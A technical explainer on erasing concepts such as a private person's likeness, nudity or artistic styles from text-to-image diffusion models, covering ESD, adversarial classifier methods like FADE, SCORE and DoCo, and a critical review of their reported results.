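# Erasing a concept from a generative model by training it against a concept classifier

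## Text-to-image models, concept erasure and classifiers trained as opponents

Concept erasure changes a trained generative model so that it no longer produces a chosen object, person, artistic style or type of content. Most of the research concerns text-to-image models, which turn a written prompt into a picture. One family of methods trains the image model against a classifier, a second neural network that receives the image model's output, or some internal stage of it, and estimates whether the prompt asked for the unwanted concept. Training adjusts the image model's weights to make that estimate as poor as possible.

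Suppose a company has released an image model that draws a recognisable likeness of Jane Doe, a private individual, whenever a user types "a photo of Jane Doe". She objects, and the company wants to remove this ability. It could delete her pictures from the training data and train the model again, but doing this for every such request takes a great deal of computation, as Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ablating Concepts in Text to Image Diffusion Models*. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, did retrain once, for version 2.0, after filtering explicit images out of the data. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that this took 150,000 GPU-hours. They also found that the filtering had only partly worked. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a nudity detector flagged 417 images from version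 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Filtering finished pictures takes much less computation, but anyone who has the code and the weights can switch the filter off. The remaining option is fine-tuning, which means resuming the training of the finished model for a short time with a new loss function.

### How the model makes a picture

A text-to-image model of this kind has a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder. The text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, roughly one per word or word fragment. The denoising network starts from random noise, $x_T$, and works through steps numbered from $T$ down to 0, where $x_0$ is the clean result. At each step $t$, the network, with weights $\theta$, receives the current noisy image $x_t$ and the encoded prompt $c$, and predicts the noise remaining in $x_t$. This prediction is written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$. The sampler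 subtracts part of the predicted noise and moves to the next step.

To train the model to predict noise, the developers add a known amount of noise $\epsilon$ to a captioned training image and adjust the weights to reduce the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2$. Stable Diffusion does all this on latents, compressed representations of images that are much smaller than the pixel grid. The decoder turns the last latent into pixels. A latent taken partway through denoising may already hold the layout of a face without the detail.

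Most systems also use classifier-free guidance, which makes pictures follow their prompts more closely. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and the sampler uses

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)], \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

The term in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes. Multiplying this difference by a number above 1 exaggerates it, so a prompt for Jane Doe yields a picture with more of whatever the network associates with her name.

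### Prompt pairs and four measures

Erasure methods that use a classifier need examples with and without the concept. A concept prompt includes the concept to be erased ("a photo of Jane Doe in a garden"), and researchers label it $C = 1$. A neutral prompt, which some papers call an "anchor prompt", is the same except that the concept is missing or replaced ("a photo of a woman in a garden"), and they label it $C = 0$. Because the two prompts are otherwise identical, any systematic difference between the pictures they produce must come from the name.

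The neutral prompt also determines what the model should draw in place of the erased concept. *FADE* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which trains against a classifier of finished images, replaces "airplane" in "a photo of an airplane" with "object". *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the neutral prompts, and pairs "a topless woman in garden" with "a woman in summer dress in garden". *TEA*'s kind of substitution gives the edited model a much more specific target than *FADE*'s.

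To judge the result, researchers need to know whether the concept is gone and whether the rest of the model still works. The residual concept rate is the share of images from concept prompts in which a separate detector still finds the concept. For a named person the detector is a face-recognition system, and for objects it is usually an image classifier. The attack success rate is the share of prompts designed to bring the concept back that succeed in doing so. Such prompts may paraphrase the request, or they may be strings that an optimisation procedure has found. Both rates estimate the same kind of quantity, which Farashah and colleagues call the concept risk:

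$$R_P(M) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\,[\phi_c(M(p))].$$

Here $M(p)$ is the image that model $M$ makes from prompt $p$, and $\phi_c$ equals 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 otherwise. The two rates differ only in $P$, the collection of prompts. A model can therefore have a residual concept rate near zero and a high attack success rate. Neither rate is more accurate than its detector. Gandikota and colleagues had to check some of their nudity results by hand because the detector gave many false positives for one class of body part.

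Two scores are used to assess the model's other abilities. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how far a set of generated images lies from a reference set, by comparing statistics of the features that an image-recognition network extracts from each. Lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, using a network trained to match pictures with captions, and higher is better. Researchers usually compute both on ordinary captions unrelated to the erased concept. The absolute values depend on the set-up, so comparisons across papers are unreliable. For the same unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, Gandikota and colleagues report a CLIP score of 0.159, while Hong, Lee and Woo report 0.277 in *All but One*.

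### ESD and the classifier inside the model

The method that most later papers use as a baseline is Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs only the name of the concept and no images. Its aim is a new model, with weights $\theta$, that gives each image $x$ the probability

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}},$$

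where $\theta^*$ are the original weights. The denominator is the probability, according to the original model, that image $x$ belongs to concept $c$. The more an image looks like the concept, the less likely the new model is to produce it, and $\eta$ sets how strong the effect is.

No separate classifier network exists to supply $P(c \mid x)$. ESD gets it from the diffusion model through Bayes' rule, by which $p(c \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid c)/p(x)$. The diffusion model already represents both of these, one by its predictions with the prompt and the other by its predictions without it. Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to $x$ turns the desired distribution into

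$$\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)].$$

A noise prediction is, up to a scaling factor, such a gradient for the noisy image. Substituting noise predictions gives the target for fine-tuning. Let $u$ be the original model's noise prediction for $x_t$ without the prompt, and $v$ its prediction with the prompt. The edited model, when it receives the prompt, should predict

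$$u - \eta\,(v - u).$$

In each training step, the model being edited partly denoises an image from the concept prompt. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that image with and without the prompt. The guidance formula, with the sign of the prompt's contribution reversed, combines these two predictions into a target. Training updates the edited model's weights to reduce the squared distance between its own noise prediction and that target. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps with one image each.

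ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the denoising network, so it acts mainly when the concept's name appears in the prompt. ESD-u changes the other layers and suppresses the concept more broadly. This makes it suitable for erasing nudity, which a prompt can lead to without naming it.

On the nudity benchmark, ESD-u reduced the number of flagged images from 796 to 134. In a study of artistic style, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five genuine works. Imitations by the unmodified model averaged 3.21, and pictures made after ESD-x had erased the artist averaged 1.12. Whole object classes were harder to erase. Across ten classes, an image classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures on average, down from 78.2%, but its accuracy on the nine classes meant to be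 kept also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Recognition of churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the model stopped drawing crosses but still drew the buildings.

Raising $\eta$ erases more of the concept but also does more damage to unrelated ones. At $\eta = 1$, ESD removed 83% of nudity cases and cut classification accuracy on unrelated objects by 7%. At $\eta = 10$, it removed 92% and cut accuracy by 34%. Hong and colleagues, who propose a competing method, report that ESD tends to replace the erased concept with something unrelated and to change the layout of other images. They also measured a slightly worse FID after ESD (14.27, up from 13.59). Gandikota and colleagues had measured a slightly better one (13.68, down from 14.50), but suggest that their reference images, which contain no nudity, may have favored the edited model.

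Fu and colleagues tested the erasure of named people, which is Jane Doe's case, on ten celebrities. A face-recognition system identified the celebrity in 98.7% of the original model's images and in 18.7% after ESD. These figures warrant some caution because they come from a preprint that presents a rival method, but an 18.7% recognition rate would still be too high for Jane Doe.

ESD is still a standard point of comparison. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) both list it as a baseline, but the second runs it for 200 iterations per erasure instead of 1,000, at ten times the original learning rate. ESD is therefore not trained in quite the same way in every paper that reports results for it.

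ESD trains on images from the changing model, but its classifier uses the original model's weights, which stay frozen throughout. If fine-tuning leaves some trace of Jane Doe that the original model did not connect with her name, the loss does not penalize it. A classifier retrained on the edited model's current output could pick up such a trace, and the next update would then push against it. It is impossible to know from the ESD experiments whether this would have dealt with the churches. A drawback of retraining is that the target changes all the time, whereas ESD is a regression towards a target computed by a fixed network.

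### Where the trained opponent came from

The best-known use of a trained opponent had nothing to do with removal. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, wanted a network that generates realistic images. They trained a generator $G$, which turns random noise $z$ into an image, together with a classifier $D$, which receives one image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from $G$. The two networks share one objective and pull it in opposite directions:

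$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Goodfellow and colleagues liken the generator to counterfeiters and the classifier to the police. In practice, training alternates between one or more updates of the classifier (one in their experiments) and one update of the generator. If the generated images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, the best possible classifier outputs one half for every image.

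Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, used the same technique to remove information. They wanted to train a classifier on labelled data from one collection (the source), such as film reviews marked as favourable or not, and have it work on unlabelled data from another (the target), such as book reviews. To do this, they wanted internal features that help judge a review but don't reveal which collection it came from. They attached two classifiers to the features. One predicted whether the review was favourable, and the other, the domain classifier, predicted whether it came from the source or the target.

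They placed a gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier. This layer leaves data unchanged on the way forward through the network, but multiplies the training signal by a negative number on the way back. A single training step therefore improves the domain classifier while shifting the features in a direction that makes its task harder. *TEA* explicitly adopts this approach, with concept prompts and neutral prompts in place of the two collections.

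In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) applied a method inspired by Ganin and colleagues to sensitive attributes. They trace the general idea of training against a predictor to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. In one experiment, a network encoded about 45,000 census records so that a second network could predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, while an adversary was trained to predict the person's gender from the same encoding. In another, on hospital records, the adversary was trained to distinguish white patients from all others. Edwards and Storkey noticed that giving everyone the same encoding satisfies the adversarial term on its own, but such an encoding reveals nothing about gender or anything else. They therefore added terms that reward accurate prediction and faithful reconstruction of the input. Concept erasure has the same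 problem, since a model that produces a grey square for every prompt also defeats the classifier. The usual remedy is a preservation loss, a penalty that keeps the edited model close to the original on neutral prompts.

Edwards and Storkey's last experiment comes closest to erasing a concept from pictures. They used about 10,000 photographs of faces and printed text at a random place on half of the training images. One network rewrote each photograph, and the adversary judged whether the rewritten version contained text. The network learned to replace the lettering with plausible skin and hair, though with flaws visible on zooming in, even though the training data never included the same face with and without text. In concept erasure for a text-to-image model, the label is one step further from the picture, because it describes the prompt instead of an input photograph. The classifier has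 to tell pictures made from "a photo of Jane Doe in a garden" from pictures made from "a photo of a woman in a garden".

If the classifier cannot tell, the company still may not have removed Jane Doe from its model. With a perfect classifier and every possible prompt, the failure would at least mean that the picture no longer depends on whether the user asked for her. But real classifiers have limited size and see a limited set of prompts. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022), a follow-up to Edwards and Storkey's method, concedes that a representation censored against a weak opponent may still reveal the unwanted information to a strong one.

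## A classifier on finished images: FADE and SCORE

The most direct way to train an image model against a concept classifier is to give the classifier finished images, because those are what a user would see. Fu and colleagues proposed a method that does this, FADE (Fair Adversarial Diffusion Erasure), in July 2025. Two months later, a team with largely the same members proposed a close relative, SCORE (Secure and Concept-Oriented Robust Erasure), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The two methods share a simple training loop that clearly shows how the game between model and classifier works. Both papers report almost complete erasure, but the numbers warrant a lot of caution because the experiments have gaps and contradictions.

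Citations of "FADE" need checking because other methods have the same name. *Fine Grained Erasure in Text to Image Diffusion based Foundation Models* (Thakral, 2025) uses the name for Fine-grained Attenuation for Diffusion Erasure, whose main aim is to keep closely related concepts intact while erasing one of them.

### The training loop

FADE involves two networks. The generator starts as a copy of the released image model. The classifier, $D$, is a small convolutional network or a classifier built on CLIP, and starts with random weights. It takes an image $x$ and outputs $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from a concept prompt. Fu and colleagues argue that it can be small because it only has to recognise one concept. They first train it alone for a few passes over pictures from the unedited model, so that the generator faces a competent opponent from the start. The loop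 then repeats the following steps:

1. Take a concept prompt and its neutral partner, and generate a picture from each, $x_c$ and $x_n$. Fu and colleagues use a moderate guidance weight of 2.0 here, which keeps the concept clearly visible in $x_c$ and out of $x_n$.
2. Update the classifier to reduce its binary cross-entropy, $-\mathbb{E}[\log D(x_c)] - \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(x_n))]$. This is small when $D(x_c)$ is near 1 and $D(x_n)$ is near 0.
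3. Update the generator to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{rem} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{pres}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{rem} = -\mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(x_c))]$ is the removal loss, $\mathcal{L}_{pres}$ is a preservation loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.
4. Test the classifier on a separate set of prompts, and stop when it outputs about 0.5 for both kinds.

Fu and colleagues found that they could update both networks at the same time, as long as they chose learning rates that kept the classifier close to optimal for the current generator. Training takes a few hundred to a few thousand steps.

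The removal loss in FADE only requires that the classifier stop recognising $x_c$ as the product of a concept prompt. It sets no target picture, whereas ESD gives the edited model a target for every noise prediction. The gradient of the classifier's output determines which features of the picture have to change. Fu and colleagues give a theorem that, against the best possible classifier, an output of 0.5 everywhere means that the picture carries no information about whether the prompt contained the concept. They stop training somewhat before full convergence to protect image quality.

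The preservation loss penalises differences between the edited model's noise predictions and the original's during part of the denoising process. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea in *Set You Straight*, which introduced ANT, the strongest competing method in FADE's experiments. ANT has no trained classifier. Li and colleagues first tried starting generation with ordinary guidance and reversing the sign of the prompt's contribution partway through. With a well-chosen switching point, a picture of a doctor kept its composition but no longer showed a doctor. Switching too early destroyed the picture's structure, and switching too late changed only fine details. ANT turns this into a fine-tuning loss. For the early steps, the target is the original model's ordinary guided prediction, and for the later steps it is the reversed one, as in ESD.

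This helped when Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities at once and tried to keep 100 others. When they applied the reversed target at every step, a celebrity detector recognised 77.9% of the portraits of people they wanted to keep. The full version of ANT, which also holds the model's unprompted predictions in place, raised this to 88.1%, against 93.9% for the unedited model. However, its erasure was slightly weaker, with 4.3% of the erased celebrities' portraits still recognisable instead of 1.9%.

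FADE also borrows ANT's idea of limiting updates mainly to the weights that matter most for the concept. Fu and colleagues generate a batch of concept images, compute the gradient of a concept-related loss, and add up its absolute values for each weight. Weights with large totals count as salient. Many of these are in the cross-attention layers, and a few are in convolution filters. The remaining weights stay frozen or change only slightly.

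The choice of salient weights matters a lot. Li and colleagues found that the selection changes with the prompt and the random seed, so they kept only the weights that passed the threshold in every one of many maps. The selection settled after about 100 maps. On the benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a detector found 743 exposed body parts in the unedited model's pictures. Fine-tuning the whole denoising network left 295. Restricting the updates with a single map did worse, leaving 323, while restricting them with the intersected maps left 23. FADE's sum over a batch should be more stable than a single map, but Fu and colleagues do not compare it with the intersection.

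### One airplane prompt through one iteration

Suppose that the concept is "airplane" and the prompt pair is "a photo of an airplane" and "a photo of an object". The scores below are invented, but the losses follow from them. Partway through training, the generator produces a jet on a runway from the concept prompt and a vase from the neutral one. The classifier outputs 0.80 for the jet and 0.30 for the vase, so its loss is

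$$-\ln 0.80 - \ln(1 - 0.30) = 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.58.$$

An update to the classifier improves these outputs to 0.90 and 0.20, and its loss falls to 0.33.

For the generator's update, the removal loss is $-\ln(1 - 0.90) = 2.30$. The vase has no effect on this loss. If the preservation loss is 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 1, the total is 2.35. The gradient runs from the classifier's output back through the pixels of the jet, the decoder and the denoising network to the salient weights. The slope of the removal loss with respect to the classifier's raw score, before the classifier squashes it into the range from 0 to 1, is exactly $D(x_c)$, so the pressure on the generator is nearly twice as strong at 0.90 as it would be at 0.50.

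Suppose the classifier had relied mainly on the wings. After the generator's update, the same starting noise might produce an aircraft with stubbier, less distinct wings. The classifier outputs 0.84 for this picture, so the removal loss is 1.83. In the next iteration the classifier can rely on the fuselage instead, and after that on the runway. If training succeeds, the classifier eventually outputs 0.5 for both pictures, and the removal loss is 0.69.

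When the neutral prompt is as vague as "an object", the removal loss pushes the generator to stop drawing the surroundings of airplanes as well as the airplanes themselves. Pictures of "an object" rarely contain runways or open sky, so the classifier can use either one to identify the prompt. A closer match, such as "a photo of a helicopter at an airport", would leave the classifier fewer differences to use.

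### What SCORE changes

The largest difference is in the generator's loss, which in SCORE covers both kinds of prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = -\mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(x_c))] - \mathbb{E}[\log D(x_n)].$$

With the jet at 0.90 and the vase at 0.20, this comes to 2.30 + 1.61 = 3.91. The generator can reduce the second term only by making the neutral picture look more like an image from an airplane prompt, which is an odd incentive in a method for removing airplanes.

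SCORE also has a stricter rule for choosing which weights to update. Fu and colleagues multiply each weight by the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to it, which roughly estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They update the top 5% and freeze the rest. However, their algorithm selects these weights only once, before the training loop, and includes no step that trains the classifier first. The gradient would then come from a classifier that has not yet learned to recognise the concept. Pre-training the classifier, as FADE does, would avoid this problem, but the description of SCORE does not mention pre-training.

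The preservation loss in SCORE has a weight of 0.1 and compares the edited model's noise predictions with those of the original, whose weights are $\theta_0$, on neutral prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{traj} = \mathbb{E}_{t < T_0}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, y_n, t) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, y_n, t)\|^2, \qquad T_0 = 0.3\,T.$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent and $y_n$ the neutral prompt. Denoising runs from $t = T$ down to 0, so $t < 0.3T$ covers the last 30% of the process, yet Fu and colleagues describe the loss as preserving early denoising. FADE's preservation loss has the same mismatch. ANT protects the steps with high $t$, which fits Li and colleagues' explanation that the early steps determine the layout. If the code for FADE and SCORE matches the formulas, the preservation loss leaves the layout stage unprotected, but if it matches the text, the formulas contain an error. Someone who implements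 either method from the paper has to guess which is right, and the two choices would probably produce quite different models.

The compute figures are also hard to reconcile. Fu and colleagues trained SCORE for 8,000 steps on eight A100 GPUs for each erasure run, and estimate that it takes 1.3 to 1.6 times as much compute as ESD. But ESD was trained for only 1,000 steps, each of which partly denoises one image, whereas every SCORE step generates at least two complete images. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues describe another set-up, 1,000 steps in about two hours on a single A100, and call it comparable to ESD. At that speed, 8,000 steps would take 16 GPU-hours, eight times as much, or 128 GPU-hours if each of the eight GPUs processed a full batch at every step. The range of 1.3 to 1.6 might refer to the compute for one step, but even that seems low.

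### Reported results

Fu and colleagues tested FADE on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ten object classes, ten celebrities, five terms for explicit content and five artistic styles. For each concept, they wrote 50 prompts that contain it. Besides ESD and ANT, they compared FADE with two methods that edit the cross-attention layers. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) computes new weights from a formula, which takes minutes. MACE (Mass Concept Erasure) trains a small add-on for each concept, then merges the add-ons into the model. The table gives the residual concept rate in percent.

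| Method | Objects | Celebrities | Explicit content | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.1 | 98.7 | 95.0 | 97.5 |
| ESD | 15.2 | 18.7 | 12.4 | 20.5 |
| UCE | 5.4 | 10.3 | 8.1 | 15.0 |
| MACE | 2.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| ANT | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| FADE | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

FADE has the lowest rate in every column, but its differences from ANT are small in absolute terms. FADE's object result is zero out of 500 pictures, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. ANT's 0.9% would be 4.5 pictures out of 500, so it must come from a different number of pictures, as must MACE's 2.1% and the unedited model's 99.1%. Fu and colleagues do not report that number.

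The object detector is an image classifier trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. Such a classifier normally assigns every picture to one of its ten classes, even a picture that contains none of them. It would probably label an occasional vase or landscape as an airplane, so a rate of exactly zero is surprising. Fu and colleagues may have ignored labels with low confidence, but they don't mention a threshold.

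FADE's test of explicit content is also easier than the one Li and colleagues used for ANT. All of FADE's test prompts contain the term to be erased, whereas the 4,703-prompt benchmark includes many prompts that lead to nudity without naming it. A low rate on FADE's test therefore doesn't show that the model can't draw explicit pictures in response to other prompts.

Fu and colleagues report a residual rate of 0.4% for SCORE on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 1.2% for ANT and 1.8% for EraseAnything, a method designed for flow models. With 50 concepts erased together, the rates were 1.5% for SCORE, 3.9% for ANT and 5.2% for MACE. Fu and colleagues also report a low success rate for jailbreak prompts and derive several bounds on the information that remains after erasure.

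The paper doesn't make clear which concepts SCORE's 0.4% covers. The experiments are supposed to span objects, celebrities, explicit content and styles, but the main results table has only one row for each method. SCORE's row there has the same residual rate, FID, CLIP score and overall score as its row in a later table for objects only. An exact match in all four columns would be very unlikely if the main table covered all four groups. If it covers objects only, the paper gives no residual rates for the other three groups, and SCORE did slightly worse on objects than FADE's reported 0.0%.

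Fu and colleagues don't compare SCORE with FADE, so the paper provides no evidence that the changes to the loss and the weight selection are improvements. FADE is missing from the tables and references, although the appendix repeats its multi-concept results under FADE's name. Neither paper compares its method with *TRACE*, in which Carter (2025) had already proposed another way to erase concepts by constraining the denoising trajectory. Carter is a co-author of both FADE and SCORE.

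### Removing one component at a time

Both papers include ablations, in which the researchers remove one part of the method and repeat the experiment. These are the results for object classes:

| Version | FADE: residual rate (%) | FADE: FID | FADE: CLIP | SCORE: residual rate (%) | SCORE: FID | SCORE: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.0 | 13.5 | 30.9 | 0.4 | 14.3 | 32.0 |
| No classifier | 7.8 | 13.6 | 31.0 | 8.1 | 14.0 | 32.1 |
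| No preservation loss | 0.0 | 20.3 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 20.4 | 27.5 |
| No restriction on weights | 0.0 | 16.1 | 29.1 | 0.5 | 16.8 | 30.2 |

Without the classifier, FADE left 7.8% of objects and 12.5% of celebrities recognisable. For this version, Fu and colleagues trained the generator to reduce the squared distance between the latent features of the concept picture and those of the neutral picture. Many of the airplanes were blurred but still airplanes. They conclude that thorough erasure is very hard without an adversary or some other strong, targeted signal. The experiment shows that the classifier works better than this substitute, but it doesn't show that a trained classifier is necessary, since ANT has none and left only 0.9% of objects recognisable in the same paper.

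Without the preservation loss, FADE still erases the concept, but the model's general quality drops sharply, with FID rising from 13.5 to 20.3 and some faces coming out distorted or blank. Edwards and Storkey noticed the same problem with uninformative encodings. Letting all the weights change does less harm, although after "airplane" was removed, a prompt for a bird sometimes gave odd results. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model had overcorrected anything with wings.

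These patterns are plausible, and the ANT experiments independently support the value of protecting early denoising and choosing weights carefully. The overall scores in the two papers are another matter. Both use a harmonic mean,

$$H = \frac{2EF}{E + F},$$

where $E$ is one minus the residual rate and $F$ is a fidelity score computed from FID and CLIP. In SCORE's ablation, $H$ (multiplied by 100) falls from 90.7 to 66.2 without the classifier. But the version without the classifier has a better FID and a better CLIP score than the full method, so its $F$ can't be lower. The full method's figures imply that $F$ is about 0.83. Combining this with $E = 0.919$ gives an $H$ of at least 87, far above the reported 66.2.

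FADE's celebrity results have the same problem. The reported $H$ without the classifier is 63.4, but both fidelity measures are slightly better than for the full method, and the formula gives at least 83. The published values of $H$ therefore do not follow from the published definition. $H$ is FADE's primary measure of success, and the claim that FADE improves on the best earlier method by 5 to 10% depends on it.

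Even a correct $H$ could be high for a model that had forgotten many other celebrities. Li and colleagues use a harmonic mean that includes how often a detector still recognises the celebrities who are meant to stay, but FADE's version replaces this with general image quality. In Jane Doe's case, the company would want to know whether erasing her had also changed other people's faces. Fu and colleagues generated pictures from 50 control prompts for each concept, but they describe the results only in general terms.

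Their description of the side effects is also more favourable than their numbers justify. They report that FADE lowers the CLIP score by 0.2% on average. The unedited model scores 31.5, while FADE scores 30.9 after erasing objects (a drop of 1.9%) and 29.8 after erasing celebrities (a drop of 5.4%). They treat a score above 30 as a sign of minimal damage, and the celebrity result is below that. With SCORE, the CLIP score is 32.0, which would mean that erasing a concept made the model follow ordinary prompts better.

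### Experiments that are mentioned but not reported

According to both abstracts, the experiments cover Stable Diffusion and FLUX, a newer and much larger image model, but neither paper has a table of results for FLUX. In the FADE paper, Fu and colleagues also refer readers to an appendix for results on individual concepts and a full table of FID and CLIP scores, but the appendix contains neither. Without results for individual concepts, readers can't tell whether FADE failed to erase one of them despite a low average.

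The multi-concept results for FADE are inconsistent too. The main text gives an $H$ of 82 for erasing 100 concepts simultaneously, while the appendix gives 82.3 for only ten object classes, with a residual rate of 1.1%. In both places, Fu and colleagues compare their result with a score of about 75 that they attribute to MACE. Li and colleagues report a score of 0.898 for MACE after erasing 100 celebrities, using the harmonic mean introduced with MACE. That metric is defined differently from $H$, so the two MACE scores are not comparable. Fu and colleagues also write that no multi-concept version of ANT was explicitly available, although Li and colleagues report results for 100 celebrities and 100 artistic styles.

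Released code would settle many of these questions. ANT's abstract links to its code, but the abstracts for FADE and SCORE do not. FADE and SCORE are both preprints, and all the results above for both methods come from their developers. Their figures for older methods are not always close to those of other researchers. SCORE's main table gives ESD an FID of 19.3, whereas Li and colleagues measured between 14.4 and 17.1 for ESD across three erasure tasks. Differences in set-up could explain some of this gap, but they would also make SCORE's advantage harder to reproduce.

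For anyone who wants to build either method, perhaps the most serious omission is how the gradient gets from the classifier to the generator's weights. With 50 steps and classifier-free guidance, a finished picture takes 100 passes through the denoising network. Computing the exact gradient requires working backwards through all of them, and either storing a huge number of intermediate values or computing them again. A less demanding option is to follow the gradient through only the last few steps. Another is to estimate the finished picture from a single noisy latent. Fu and colleagues do not specify which of these they used in either paper's account of training. If the gradient reached only the last few steps, the classifier could still influence the details of a picture, but it would have little direct influence on the layout, which the earlier steps had already fixed.

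## A classifier on partly denoised latents: DoCo

*Unlearning Concepts in Diffusion Model via Concept Domain Correction* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced DoCo (Domain Correction) over a year before FADE, and appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025. DoCo's classifier receives a latent that has gone through only one denoising step, rather than a finished picture. For each latent, the gradient from the classifier to the image model's weights therefore passes through the denoising network once, instead of the 100 times that a finished picture can require.

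### One training step

Suppose the concept is Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, and the neutral prompt asks for a cat. A training step works as follows:

1. Take a picture $x_0$ that the original model has generated.
2. Choose a step $t$ and add the matching amount of noise, $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. Here $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is a lot.
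3. Let the model that is being edited predict the noise in $x_t$, given either the concept prompt $c^*$ or the neutral prompt $c$.
4. Use this prediction to denoise once, which gives $x_{t-1}$.
5. Ask the classifier which of the two prompts the model received.

Let $z_{\text{neutral}}$ be the result of step 4 when the neutral prompt produced the starting picture and also guides the denoising, and let $z_{\text{concept}}$ be the result when the concept prompt does both. The game that Wu and colleagues define is then

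$$\min_{\theta} \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[\log D(z_{\text{neutral}})] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(z_{\text{concept}}))].$$

$D$ is the estimated probability that the latent came from the neutral prompt, the reverse of FADE's convention. Both terms depend on the image model's weights, so the formula, read literally, also rewards the model for making its neutral results look like Grumpy Cat, as SCORE's loss does.

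The classifier is a PatchGAN, a small convolutional network that outputs a grid of scores for different regions instead of a single score. It has five layers, each with 4 × 4 kernels and a stride of 2. With standard padding, these layers reduce Stable Diffusion's usual 64 × 64 latents to a 2 × 2 grid of scores, each of which depends on almost the entire latent. The classifier can therefore use overall composition as well as local texture.

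Training takes 2,000 iterations with a batch size of 8 on two A100 GPUs. The first 1,000 iterations update only the classifier, so the image model changes only during the last 1,000.

### Matching distributions instead of pairs

Wu and colleagues describe the classifier as a simulated membership inference attack, which is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The comparison is loose, because DoCo's classifier distinguishes between two prompts and doesn't determine whether a photograph was in the training set. Even if the classifier couldn't distinguish between the prompts at all, an attacker might still be able to tell that the company had trained its model on Jane Doe's photographs.

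Wu and colleagues' main argument for an adversary is that the erasure should generalise better. Concept Ablation, the method from *Ablating Concepts in Text to Image Diffusion Models*, minimises the squared difference between the noise predictions for a concept prompt and a neutral prompt. They argue that this makes the result depend on the prompts used in training, whereas matching the two distributions of outputs should remove the concept more generally.

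This argument is weaker than it sounds. If the squared difference were zero for every noisy input, the two distributions would also match, so Concept Ablation has the stricter goal on the training prompts. DoCo's classifier also receives only latents made with training prompts, so its loss doesn't directly cover any other prompts.

A classifier could still have a practical advantage, because neither method reaches its goal exactly. Squared error weights every part of the prediction equally, and the features that make a face recognisable may account for only a small part of the total error. A classifier can learn to give those features more weight. This might make erasure more thorough and help it generalise to new prompts, but it needs to be tested.

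### Two different starting pictures

A more specific problem with the formula is that the starting picture comes from the neutral prompt in the first term and from the concept prompt in the second. The classifier may therefore be able to recognise Grumpy Cat in the starting picture, whatever the edited model predicts.

The size of this effect depends on the noise schedule. In Stable Diffusion's standard schedule of 1,000 steps, $x_{500}$ is about 0.53 times the clean latent plus 0.85 times the noise. At step 900, the clean latent still has a weight of 0.12, and at low noise levels the starting picture is plainly visible. Going from step 500 to step 499 subtracts less than 1% of the predicted noise. A 50-step sampler, which moves from step 500 to step 480, subtracts about 6%. In both cases, most of what the classifier receives was already in $x_t$, so the edited model has little influence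 over it.

If training follows the formula, a strong classifier should be able to tell the two kinds of latent apart even after perfect erasure. An output of 0.5 would then suggest that the classifier was weak, and high accuracy would not show that the model could still draw Grumpy Cat. But the gradient could be useful, because it would push the model, when given the concept prompt, to treat Grumpy Cat's features as noise and remove them. DoCo could therefore erase concepts without approaching the equilibrium that motivates it.

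The method's written description, unlike the formula, mentions only starting pictures made with the neutral prompt. Both predictions would then start from the same kind of picture, and only the prompt could reveal which was which.

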